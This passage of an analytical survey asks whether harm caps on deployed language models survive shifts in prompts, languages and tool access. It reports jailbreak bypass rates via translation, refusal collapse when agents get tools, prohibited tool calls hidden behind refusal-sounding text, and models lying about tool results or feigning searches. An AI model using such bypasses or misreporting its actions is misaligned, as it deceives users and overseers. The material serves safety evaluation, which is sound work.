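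*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) traces the problem to lost information. Even if the harm rate of each full prompt is stable, the harm rate given φ(x) is guaranteed to be stable under every possible shift only if φ is invertible, meaning that the prompt can be reconstructed from φ(x). But an invertible representation can't create overlap that the prompts didn't already have. The paper's bound on the new error therefore has three terms. A developer can estimate the reweighted old error and the penalty for missing overlap, but can't observe the third term, which is for lost information.

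They also show that no amount of old data can determine which information is safe to drop. In their example, each point has two coordinates, and its label depends only on whether the second is positive. In the old data the coordinates always have opposite signs, so either one predicts the label perfectly. In the new data they always have the same sign. Each coordinate by itself has the same distribution in both sets, so both look like ideal representations. A predictor that uses the second coordinate makes no errors on the new data, while one that uses the first is always wrong.

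It is often enough for the old data to cover the new data, as Johansson and colleagues point out; the two distributions don't have to be equal. They kept all the digits in the old images, so coverage was complete, and removed some from the new ones. Training for invariance did steadily worse as they removed more digits, though training on the old images alone would have been a good baseline. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) sets out when each family of invariance methods succeeds or fails for one precisely defined type of shift.

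### Keeping only what predicts harm

A representation can also drop information selectively. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study how an email's politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply. This requires comparing polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike. But the full text determines whether an email is polite, so no polite email has a rude match, and overlap seems impossible.

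One solution is to keep only the information that predicts the outcome. For each email, a language model predicts the outcome if the email were polite and the outcome if it were rude. A doubly robust estimator then uses these two numbers in place of the text. This removes wording that shows politeness but doesn't otherwise affect the reply, so polite and rude emails can match.

Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. Their estimates had less bias than those from the language model's predictions alone in seven of eight settings. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for the simpler method. A developer who relied on such intervals would still be wrong much more often than the intended 5% of the time. Among real complaints about financial companies, polite ones seemed slightly less likely to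 get a timely response, but the adjusted estimate was that politeness increased the chance by about 20 percentage points.

To use the idea for a cap, the developer would compare logged and new prompts instead of rude and polite emails, and would represent each prompt by a single number, its predicted harm rate. Gui and Veitch didn't test this analogous use, but the logic carries over. Grouping prompts with the same true harm rate can't bias the average, however different the prompts look. For example, a recipe request and a homework question with the same rate can share a group, and a change in the proportion of recipes then doesn't affect the average.

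The predictor learned from the logs, so it may be wrong about prompts unlike those in them. In the earlier example, 2% of new prompts are in a language missing from the logs, but the predictor still produces a number for each. If it predicts the same low harm for them as for ordinary prompts, grouping by predicted harm puts the two together and hides the overlap violation. The forecast is then 0.003594, although the true average could be as high as 0.0236. Before grouping prompts this way, the developer should therefore look for unfamiliar ones in a more detailed representation, for example with a classifier two-sample test.

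Harm is also so rare that a sample of 4,000 prompts contains only about four adversarial ones, too few for the predictor to learn what makes them different.

### Signals inside the model

The model that answers a prompt also forms an internal representation of it, which may contain more relevant information than a category or a general-purpose embedding. As the model processes the prompt, each layer adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A probe is a simple function that estimates some property of the prompt from these numbers.

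Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for signs of a prompt's harmful intent inside 12 small models from four families. Each family had three versions: a base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one from which others had removed the ability to refuse. The method uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction in the residual stream that most clearly separates the two groups. A new prompt's score is its position along this direction.

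The scores separated the groups with an average AUROC of 0.982 (AUROC is another name for the AUC, where 1 means perfect separation). The direction also worked on collections of harmful prompts that were not used to find it, where the lowest AUROC for any model was 0.941. In three larger models, of up to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was still 0.98 to 0.99.

Several of the other results are less encouraging for a developer who wants to use such a score as φ(x):

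- With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probes caught 79.7% of harmful ones on average. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30%.
- A direction may not survive further training. When Llorente-Saguer applied the base Gemma-3 model's direction to the version without refusals, the AUROC fell to 0.900 and the detection rate to 10%.
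- Two ways of reading the same layer gave directions about 73° apart, so a probe doesn't identify a unique "harm feature" in the model.
- Before cleaning, punctuation alone separated the main harmful and harmless collections with an AUROC above 0.99, because the harmful prompts ended in full stops. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation, but subtler differences in style may remain.

The tests used single, cleanly written English prompts. They didn't include adversarial wording or long conversations, which are the cases a developer would worry about most.

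Even a good detector can be a poor representation when harm is rare. Suppose a probe flags 79.7% of adversarial prompts in the running example and 1% of all others, and the developer classifies prompts only by whether they are flagged. In the logs, only about 7% of flagged prompts are adversarial, and the harm rate for flagged prompts is 0.022. In new traffic, 45% of flagged prompts are adversarial. Applying the logged harm rates to the new shares of flagged and unflagged prompts gives a forecast of about 0.00074, which is below the cap, but the true average is 0.0036. A developer who knew the probe's detection and false-alarm rates could avoid this error by calculating the true share of adversarial prompts, but only if those rates were the same for new prompts.

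Two other studies train models to respond to the meaning of a prompt instead of its style. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, found that a probe could tell harmful from harmless requests with over 98% accuracy at the end of the prompt. When they forced the model to begin its reply in a compliant tone, the same probe's accuracy dropped close to chance. They conclude that the signal of harmful intent fades, but it may instead move to a different direction, where a fixed probe no longer detects it. Their prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca, the sources of the collections that Llorente-Saguer could separate by punctuation, so surface features such as punctuation may explain part of the initial 98%.

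Zhou and colleagues then trained a better probe on many versions of each request, so that it gives similar outputs for the same request in different styles and spreads different requests apart. They prove that such a probe recovers the intent under two assumptions: intent and style are independent in the training data, and the variations used in training connect every style to every other. The researchers can satisfy both assumptions in data they construct. In real traffic, intent and style are probably related, since people with harmful aims have more reason to disguise their requests. Someone may also invent a style that the training data didn't contain.

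Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, address this last problem by training models on 72,000 trick questions, most of them unrelated to safety. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The obvious answer, walking, overlooks that the car has to be there. They hope that a model that learns to look past misleading wording will also do so when the wording hides a harmful request.

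Wang and colleagues model a disguise as a movement in the space of surface features, with two parts. One part lies along directions that varied in training, and good performance on the trick questions limits its effect on the model. The other lies along directions that training never covered, so robustness to it is "not guaranteed by this training data", though the model may be robust anyway. This is the overlap condition applied to prompt wording. They did not measure these directions in their models, so a developer can't yet use the theory to tell which new disguises are covered.

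### Harmful intent and harmful output

A cap limits harmful responses, and a score for harmful intent predicts those only if the model reliably responds to harmful prompts with harmful answers. The models with their refusals removed had an AUROC for harmful intent within 0.003 of that of the instruction-tuned versions they came from, although removing the refusals should make them far more likely to comply. The same intent score can therefore go with very different harm rates in different models.

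Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in the models' written reasoning. They compared models that had received only safety training with models that had studied the trick questions first. The two groups worked out what a disguised request was asking for about equally often, within two percentage points. But the second group was 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule to its reply before any harmful planning began. Its rate of unsafe or controversial responses was also lower in all nine comparisons, by 12 points on average. The researchers trained each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but recognising what a request asks for and refusing it are evidently different steps.

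Even within a single model, representing prompts by intent alone can be insufficient to predict harm. Suppose the model refuses every open request for malware but answers 20% of disguised ones. If a fifth of malware requests are disguised, the harm rate for malware requests is 4%. If users learn to disguise their requests and the share rises to three fifths, the rate rises to 12%, although the intent and the model are the same. A probe that removes style is useful for deciding what the model ought to refuse, but φ(x) has to keep style to predict what the model will do, because style is one of the causes of harm.

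Harm also occurs without harmful intent. The child who asks about tablets and the user who wants old files deleted mean no harm, so an intent score would group their prompts with ordinary ones.

A better candidate for φ(x) would combine what the user is asking for, how they phrase it, whether the model's internal state points towards refusal, and which tools the model can use. To check a combination, the developer can divide one month's prompts into groups with similar values of φ(x), measure the harm rate in each group, and then grade responses to the next month's prompts in the same groups. If a group's harm rate differs between the two months by more than sampling error, the representation is missing something that affects harm, or the grouping is too coarse.

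## How far do real prompts move, and does harm move with them?

Real prompts change noticeably within months and differ even more between regions. There is less evidence on whether average harm changes too, because studies of real traffic rarely grade harm, and studies that grade harm mostly use prompts meant to provoke it.

### Changes in real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, present a framework called LENS for comparing real prompts from different settings. They took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that users sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. From these they built 192 pairs of old and new prompts:

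- 64 pairs differ in time. They split the data into 12 periods and paired everything up to one period with prompts from a later one.
- 56 pairs differ in user group. They identified users by IP address and grouped them by how early they had started and how many prompts they sent per day.
- 72 pairs differ in region, using nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

Their main measure, MAUVE, compares two collections of texts by how often their texts fall in each part of an embedding space. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean greater similarity. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between time periods and only 0.05 between regions. Prompts written further apart in time differed more.

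Other measures showed smaller differences. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, fell from 0.57 for random samples to 0.49 between user groups. The Δ-score, which measures how well one set of texts represents another, fell from 0.50 to 0.47. Perplexity measures how poorly a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones, and it stayed close to its value for random samples.

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of representative prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format. Heavy users often reused templates. Prompts from different regions reflected local culture and sometimes showed that English was the writer's second language. Changes like these can produce a large distance without making any response more harmful.

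To measure the effect on performance, the researchers trained two copies of the same base model for each pair. They trained the mismatched copy on the old prompts and the matched copy on prompts from the same setting as the new ones. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers to 100 new prompts. The table shows averages over three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Change | MAUVE | Mismatched copy lost | Mismatched copy won |
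|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, means that the mismatched copy lost 73% of comparisons on average, not that quality fell by 73%. User groups differed least by MAUVE but had almost the highest loss rate, so MAUVE distance was a poor guide to the loss rate. The test over time was milder by design, because the matched copy was also trained on data from the earlier periods. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, not which was more harmful, so these results don't show whether a cap on expected harm would have held.

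Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with real queries showed that safety benchmarks are a poor substitute for real prompts. Part of the gap in text similarity is expected, because real queries cover so many subjects that two random ones would probably also have little in common. But Kaur also measured distances between whole collections, and the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, while deployment also includes deliberate attacks.

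### The same requests in new tasks and subjects

A more direct test keeps the harmful requests the same and changes the setting. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues did this with four benchmarks and five older models in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026). They first asked the models to summarise each prompt instead of responding to it. In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to fit finance, sports, social media or chemical engineering while keeping their intent. Each benchmark's own automatic classifier graded the outputs.

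The table shows part of the results for ToxiGen, which contains hateful statements, and for 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each figure is the share of responses that the classifier flagged.

| Model | ToxiGen, original | ToxiGen, summary | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, summary | HarmBench, finance | HarmBench, sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
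| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4% | 34.3% | 89.0% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 19.1% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.8% | 28.5% | 31.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 32.0% |

The mix of requests stayed the same, so the changes come from the measured harm rate of requests with the same intent. But much of the increase on ToxiGen may be due to the grader. The models had instructions to summarise the input's intent without carrying it out, and a faithful summary of a hateful statement repeats the hateful idea. GPT-3.5-Turbo's refusal rate on a third benchmark, DoNotAnswer, fell from 92.0% to 37.5%, but this may not reflect more harm either, because a summary of a dangerous question does not answer it. On HarmBench, where the classifier detects successful attacks, summarising reduced the measured harm.

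The changes of subject are also hard to interpret. Mistral-7B's rate on HarmBench fell from 89.0% to 15.2% in finance but only to 71.7% in sports. The model may really have behaved differently, GPT-4o may have made some requests milder, or the classifier may have missed harm in financial language. Gugg and colleagues say detected harm generally fell because domain-specific vocabulary easily fools the classifiers. When they ran all four classifiers on the same responses, most pairs agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, partly because some classifiers detect refusals and others detect toxic language.

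So the measured harm rate of requests with the same intent can vary greatly with the task and the subject, though some of that variation may come from the grader.

### Other languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that in 2023, translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate at which they bypassed one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Later work found that even without adversarial intent, prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as prompts in languages with plenty of training data.

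Differences found more recently are smaller and less uniform. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English. Jailbreaks were the weakest category, with only about 50% of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, though, English responses were acceptable less often than those in the best other language, by about 8% for one model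 and 14% for the other.

The institutes also compared a model grader with the human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the model grader accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. An automatic grader can therefore underestimate harm, and by different amounts in different languages.

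Harm rates also differ between languages in smaller models. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but 35 (9.3%) to 375 machine-translated versions in five other languages. With only 75 prompts, a true English rate of up to about 3.9% is plausible. The reported significance test (p = 0.0013) also treats the 375 translations as independent, although they are five versions of the same prompts. The comparison leaves out copyright prompts because the model reproduced song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. A lower harm rate in a new language can therefore reflect a lack of ability instead of better safeguards.

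Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated several benchmarks into 11 languages and tested small models on them. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones, so a developer can't take a correction for a language from one model and apply it to another.

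These studies mostly translate English prompts, and people who write in their own language may ask for different things. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested this by comparing translations with culturally localised versions. Translated prompts broke the safeguards of four open models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Localisation reduced the attack success rate for five of seven leading models on HarmBench, but raised it for Apertus-8B. The *Translational Note* treats its figures as a lower bound because guardrails do worse on localised text, but these results suggest that localisation can either raise or lower the success rate.

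The effect of a less safe language on a cap depends on its share of traffic. In the running example, suppose a new language makes up 2% of traffic, has the same mix of prompts as the logs, and triples the harm rate for every kind of prompt. The average harm rate rises from 0.000588 to about 0.000612. The language would need about 35% of traffic to break the cap of 0.001. These figures assume that the ratio, which researchers measured on harmful requests, also applies to ordinary ones.

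### From chat to tools

Giving a model tools has a larger effect in these tests. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, to eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one condition, the models had no tools and were to reply in ordinary text. In another, they had the tools needed for the task and were explicitly told to carry it out.

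All eight models refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B looked almost equally safe in chat, with refusal rates of 94.1% and 93.5%. With tools, their rates were 9.6% and 78.0%, so the chat rates gave little indication of which model would be safer as an agent.

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested intermediate conditions. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when no tools were available. Showing the models the tools while still telling them to reply in prose accounted for 35% to 88% of the final drop. But the grader also changed when the tools were introduced, from a safety model that judged the responses to a program that looked for the relevant tool calls. The wording changed between conditions too, so the tools may not account for the whole drop.

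A direction inside the models that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat still did so fairly well when the models had tools, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same position along this direction, models that refused in chat often complied when they had tools. A developer who used this position as φ(x) without also recording tool access would put requests with very different harm rates in the same group.

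In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the models refused in chat. When the models had tools, 20 fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as requesting protected health data or bypassing an approval. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests. The table's last column gives the paper's main measure, which is the share of the requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

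| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |

The main measure counts only changes for the worse. It leaves out requests that a model answered in chat but did not act on with tools, while a cap on average harm has to include changes in both directions. For three of the five models, unsafe tool calls were less common than failures to refuse in chat. This doesn't show that tools made those models safer, because an answer that isn't a refusal may be harmless, and the rules don't count harmful text. A low rate of unsafe calls can also reflect reluctance to use tools at all. Command R made a tool call on only 11% of harmful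 requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

Replacing the developer's neutral instructions in the system prompt with explicit safety reminders also lowered the share in the last column, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Reweighting old chat logs can't correct for a change in the tools or in these instructions.

A grader that reads only text may miss harm done through tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases where a model made a prohibited tool call while its text sounded like a refusal. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models on jailbreak scenarios and found 219 such cases even when the system prompt reinforced safety. If the logs contain only the text, a grader would count these responses as harmless.

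### Safety limits on new patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested how algorithms trained to limit average harm perform on new cases. They trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Like Safe RLHF, the algorithms maximise a reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. Kwon and colleagues then checked two clinical targets: blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time, and a risk index below 5.

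Eight algorithms were each trained on one simulated patient per diabetes type and age group, then tested on patients not used in training. In training, seven of the eight met the targets for time in glucose range and risk index on average, but all seven missed both targets on the new patients. PPO-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, kept glucose in range 85.3% of the time in training but 75.2% on new patients, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, was far from the targets both in training and on new patients.

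The mix of cases changes here, but stability also fails, because patients differ in their sensitivity to insulin and in how quickly they absorb it, and the algorithm can't observe these traits directly. The same recommendation can therefore have different results in situations that look the same. Similarly, the text of the question about tablets didn't show whether a nurse or a child was asking.

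The test was also severe because the algorithm trained on a single patient, with much less variety than a chatbot's logs would contain, and because the simulated runs lasted one day in training but seven in the test. The result is a clear example of how a limit met in training can fail, but it doesn't show how often a cap based on millions of conversations would fail.

### From hard prompts to ordinary traffic

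Most of the language-model results on harm come from deliberately hard prompts, which in the running example belong with the adversarial 0.1% of the logs. If the harm rate on adversarial prompts rose by more than about 41 percentage points, the average would exceed the cap even if the mix of prompts stayed the same. A rise of 10 points would use up only about a quarter of that margin. Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusal fell by more than 41 points in three of the eight models they tested. So giving every user access to tools could push average harm over a cap through rare prompts alone, if AgentHarm's tasks resemble what real attackers send.

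A developer can't simply apply changes measured in percentage points to ordinary prompts, whose harm rate in the example is 0.0001. Applying a ratio, as in the language example, is more plausible, but these benchmark comparisons don't test whether the ratio is the same for recipes and homework as for requests about weapons. They also don't show how common each kind of request is. For that, a developer needs graded samples of actual traffic, such as those OpenAI collected across successive ChatGPT deployments.

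Harm in ordinary traffic can also increase in ways that a refusal benchmark can't detect. For example, an agent may rightly agree to clear out old files but delete the wrong ones. If errors like this raised the harm rate of ordinary prompts from 0.0001 to 0.0006, the average would reach 0.00108 and exceed the cap, even if the model handled every adversarial prompt as before. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary prompts, the developer would expect about six harmful responses instead of one.

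## How well does replaying old conversations predict harm after release?

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used replay, in which a new model answers recorded conversations, to forecast how often three ChatGPT models would misbehave. They then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. This is the most direct test so far of whether harm rates measured on logs carry over to later traffic. Replay usually got the direction of large changes right. But for GPT-5.4, the only model with forecasts made before anyone had seen the outcome, replay's estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest errors came mostly from flaws in the replay and less from new prompts.

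### The method

The procedure, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
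4. Fix the instructions for the grader, grade the responses and record the rate in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

In the cap's notation, the forecast from replay is E_P[h], where h is the new model's harm rate and P is the old traffic. Harm after release is E_Q[h], the same model's average harm rate on the new traffic Q. Replay therefore accounts for the change of model but not for a change in prompts.

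It also covers only one response per conversation. A new model might lead users into different conversations, which old logs can't contain. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The data and the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers excluded business accounts, API and Codex traffic, and some other conversations, including those of OpenAI's employees. They excluded the same kinds of traffic before and after release, so the comparison can't reveal prediction errors for that traffic.

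Eleven of the 20 categories are types of disallowed content, such as harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as lying about tool results. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the replay after the model's release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but not entirely before release.

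Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. The first is to assume that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The second is to use OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which consist of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the disallowed-content categories.

### Predicting rises and falls

Over the three releases, the real rate of one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard-prompt tests did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

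The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. Three of these concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response to the hard prompts, so the tests showed no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong prediction. Without these three ties, the hard-prompt tests were right in 7 cases out of 10. But the ties also show a weakness of such tests, since the rate of extremist content did change in actual use.

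For smaller changes, replay had no advantage over the hard-prompt tests. It predicted the direction correctly for 8 of 14, compared with 9 for the tests. Its only wrong direction on a large change was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% figure but left out the less favourable comparison with the previous model's rates.

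### Predicting the rates

A cap requires an estimate of the rate itself, which is harder than predicting the direction of change. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. Its last row adds up all 11 types of disallowed content, so a response containing two types counts twice.

| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
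| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| All disallowed content | 241.6 | 221.5 | 311.5 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the forecast rate.

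Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are always common and others always rare. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

The study's main test compared these two methods. The researchers scored each prediction by how surprising the observed count would be if the prediction were right. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If each category were equally likely to favour either method, the average would favour replay at least this much 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that replay is better overall. Neither the original forecasts nor the revised ones passed this test (p = 0.64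 and 0.20).

A few common categories dominate the average. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking made replay look much worse overall, while lying about tools made it look much better. On disallowed content alone, the two methods performed almost equally.

Replay had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly because the categories are grouped by how much they changed, and assuming no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will change a lot, but can see where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer than the old rate to the true rate in four of them.

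The evidence against the hard-prompt tests is somewhat stronger. The researchers turned these tests into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0. Replay did better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcome.

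The direction of the errors also matters for a cap. The forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 types of disallowed content. The actual total for disallowed content was 1.4 times the forecast. A developer with a cap of 300 violations per 100,000 responses would have expected GPT-5.4 to meet it comfortably, but the model would have exceeded it.

### Separating new prompts from flaws in the replay

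A forecast can be wrong because users send different prompts after release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. For example, a web search may return different results in the replay. In that case stability fails, because the same prompt has a different harm rate in the replay than in the product.

Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own deployment. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be its rate on replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) its rate on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, and r(5.4) its real rate. Then

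r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left-hand side is the forecast error. The ratio of the two replays measures the effect of new prompts, because both use the same model, replay conditions and grader. The ratio of r(5.4 → 5.4) to the real rate measures the effect of the replay conditions, because the prompts come from the same deployment.

The two effects can cancel out. If new prompts doubled the harm rate after release and the replay conditions doubled the predicted rate, the forecast would be exactly right. An accurate forecast therefore does not prove that the prompts stayed the same.

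With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so flaws in the replay must account for at least a factor of 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the real product, and they say they have since fixed it.

This comparison is the best available measurement of how much prompt shift changes harm in real traffic, because it used real prompts and the same model, and it measured harm. Prompts several weeks to three months older gave harm rates of the right order of magnitude in all 20 categories, which is encouraging.

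But 2.5 is only the largest error observed at one release, and other releases could have larger errors. In rare categories, some of the error may also be due to chance. For example, the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 would correspond to only two or three responses among 200,000.

The result also doesn't cover releases that add new tools or abilities. Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what the model can do. If a release lets ChatGPT send emails for the first time, the old conversations contain no requests made with that tool in mind, so overlap fails. A more capable model may also attract tasks that users wouldn't have given its predecessor. The study excluded Codex and API traffic, where tools matter most, and it measured GPT-5.4 only from one to three weeks after release, so the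 data don't include uses or tricks that people discovered later.

### How much slack a cap would need

If new prompts can raise a harm rate by a factor of 2.5, the forecast has to be at most τ/2.5, or 40% of the cap. In the running example, the cap is 0.001 (100 per 100,000 responses), so the forecast can be at most 0.0004. The logged average is 0.000588, or 59% of the cap, and an increase by a factor of 2.5 would bring it to 0.00147, well above the cap.

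This margin accounts only for new prompts and assumes the replay is perfect. Covering an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would require a forecast below 5% of the cap. For all disallowed content combined, where errors in different categories partly offset each other, a forecast of 71% of the cap would have been low enough for GPT-5.4.

The figures for sexual content show what a margin would have achieved. Suppose OpenAI had capped this category at 100 per 100,000.

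| Model | Forecast | Actual rate | Forecast below 100? | Forecast below 40? | Cap met in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0 | 53.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8 | 88.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Yes | No | No |

Without a margin, all three models pass the test, but GPT-5.4 breaks the cap. With the margin, only GPT-5.2 passes, and it needs almost all of the slack. The margin also makes GPT-5.1 fail, although it would have met the cap. Three cases are too few to show how often either mistake would happen.

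### Changes while the model stays the same

Harm rates also vary from week to week while the same model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next in the median category, but smaller in the categories that varied most.

The prompts are only one possible cause, since OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the deployments. Chance may also contribute. If the weekly rates come from the same samples, the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations amount to about 14,000 a week, and a category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce only one or two cases in a typical week.

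The GPT-5.4 forecasts used GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and none from the last weeks before the new model's release in March. A long window may give wider coverage and make the forecast less sensitive to seasonal effects, but the researchers now think that using only the most recent traffic might have been better. A shorter window contains fewer conversations, though, so estimates for rare categories would be less precise. The averaging period also matters for a cap, because a model can meet a limit on average over two months and still exceed it in several individual weeks.

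### Replaying much older conversations

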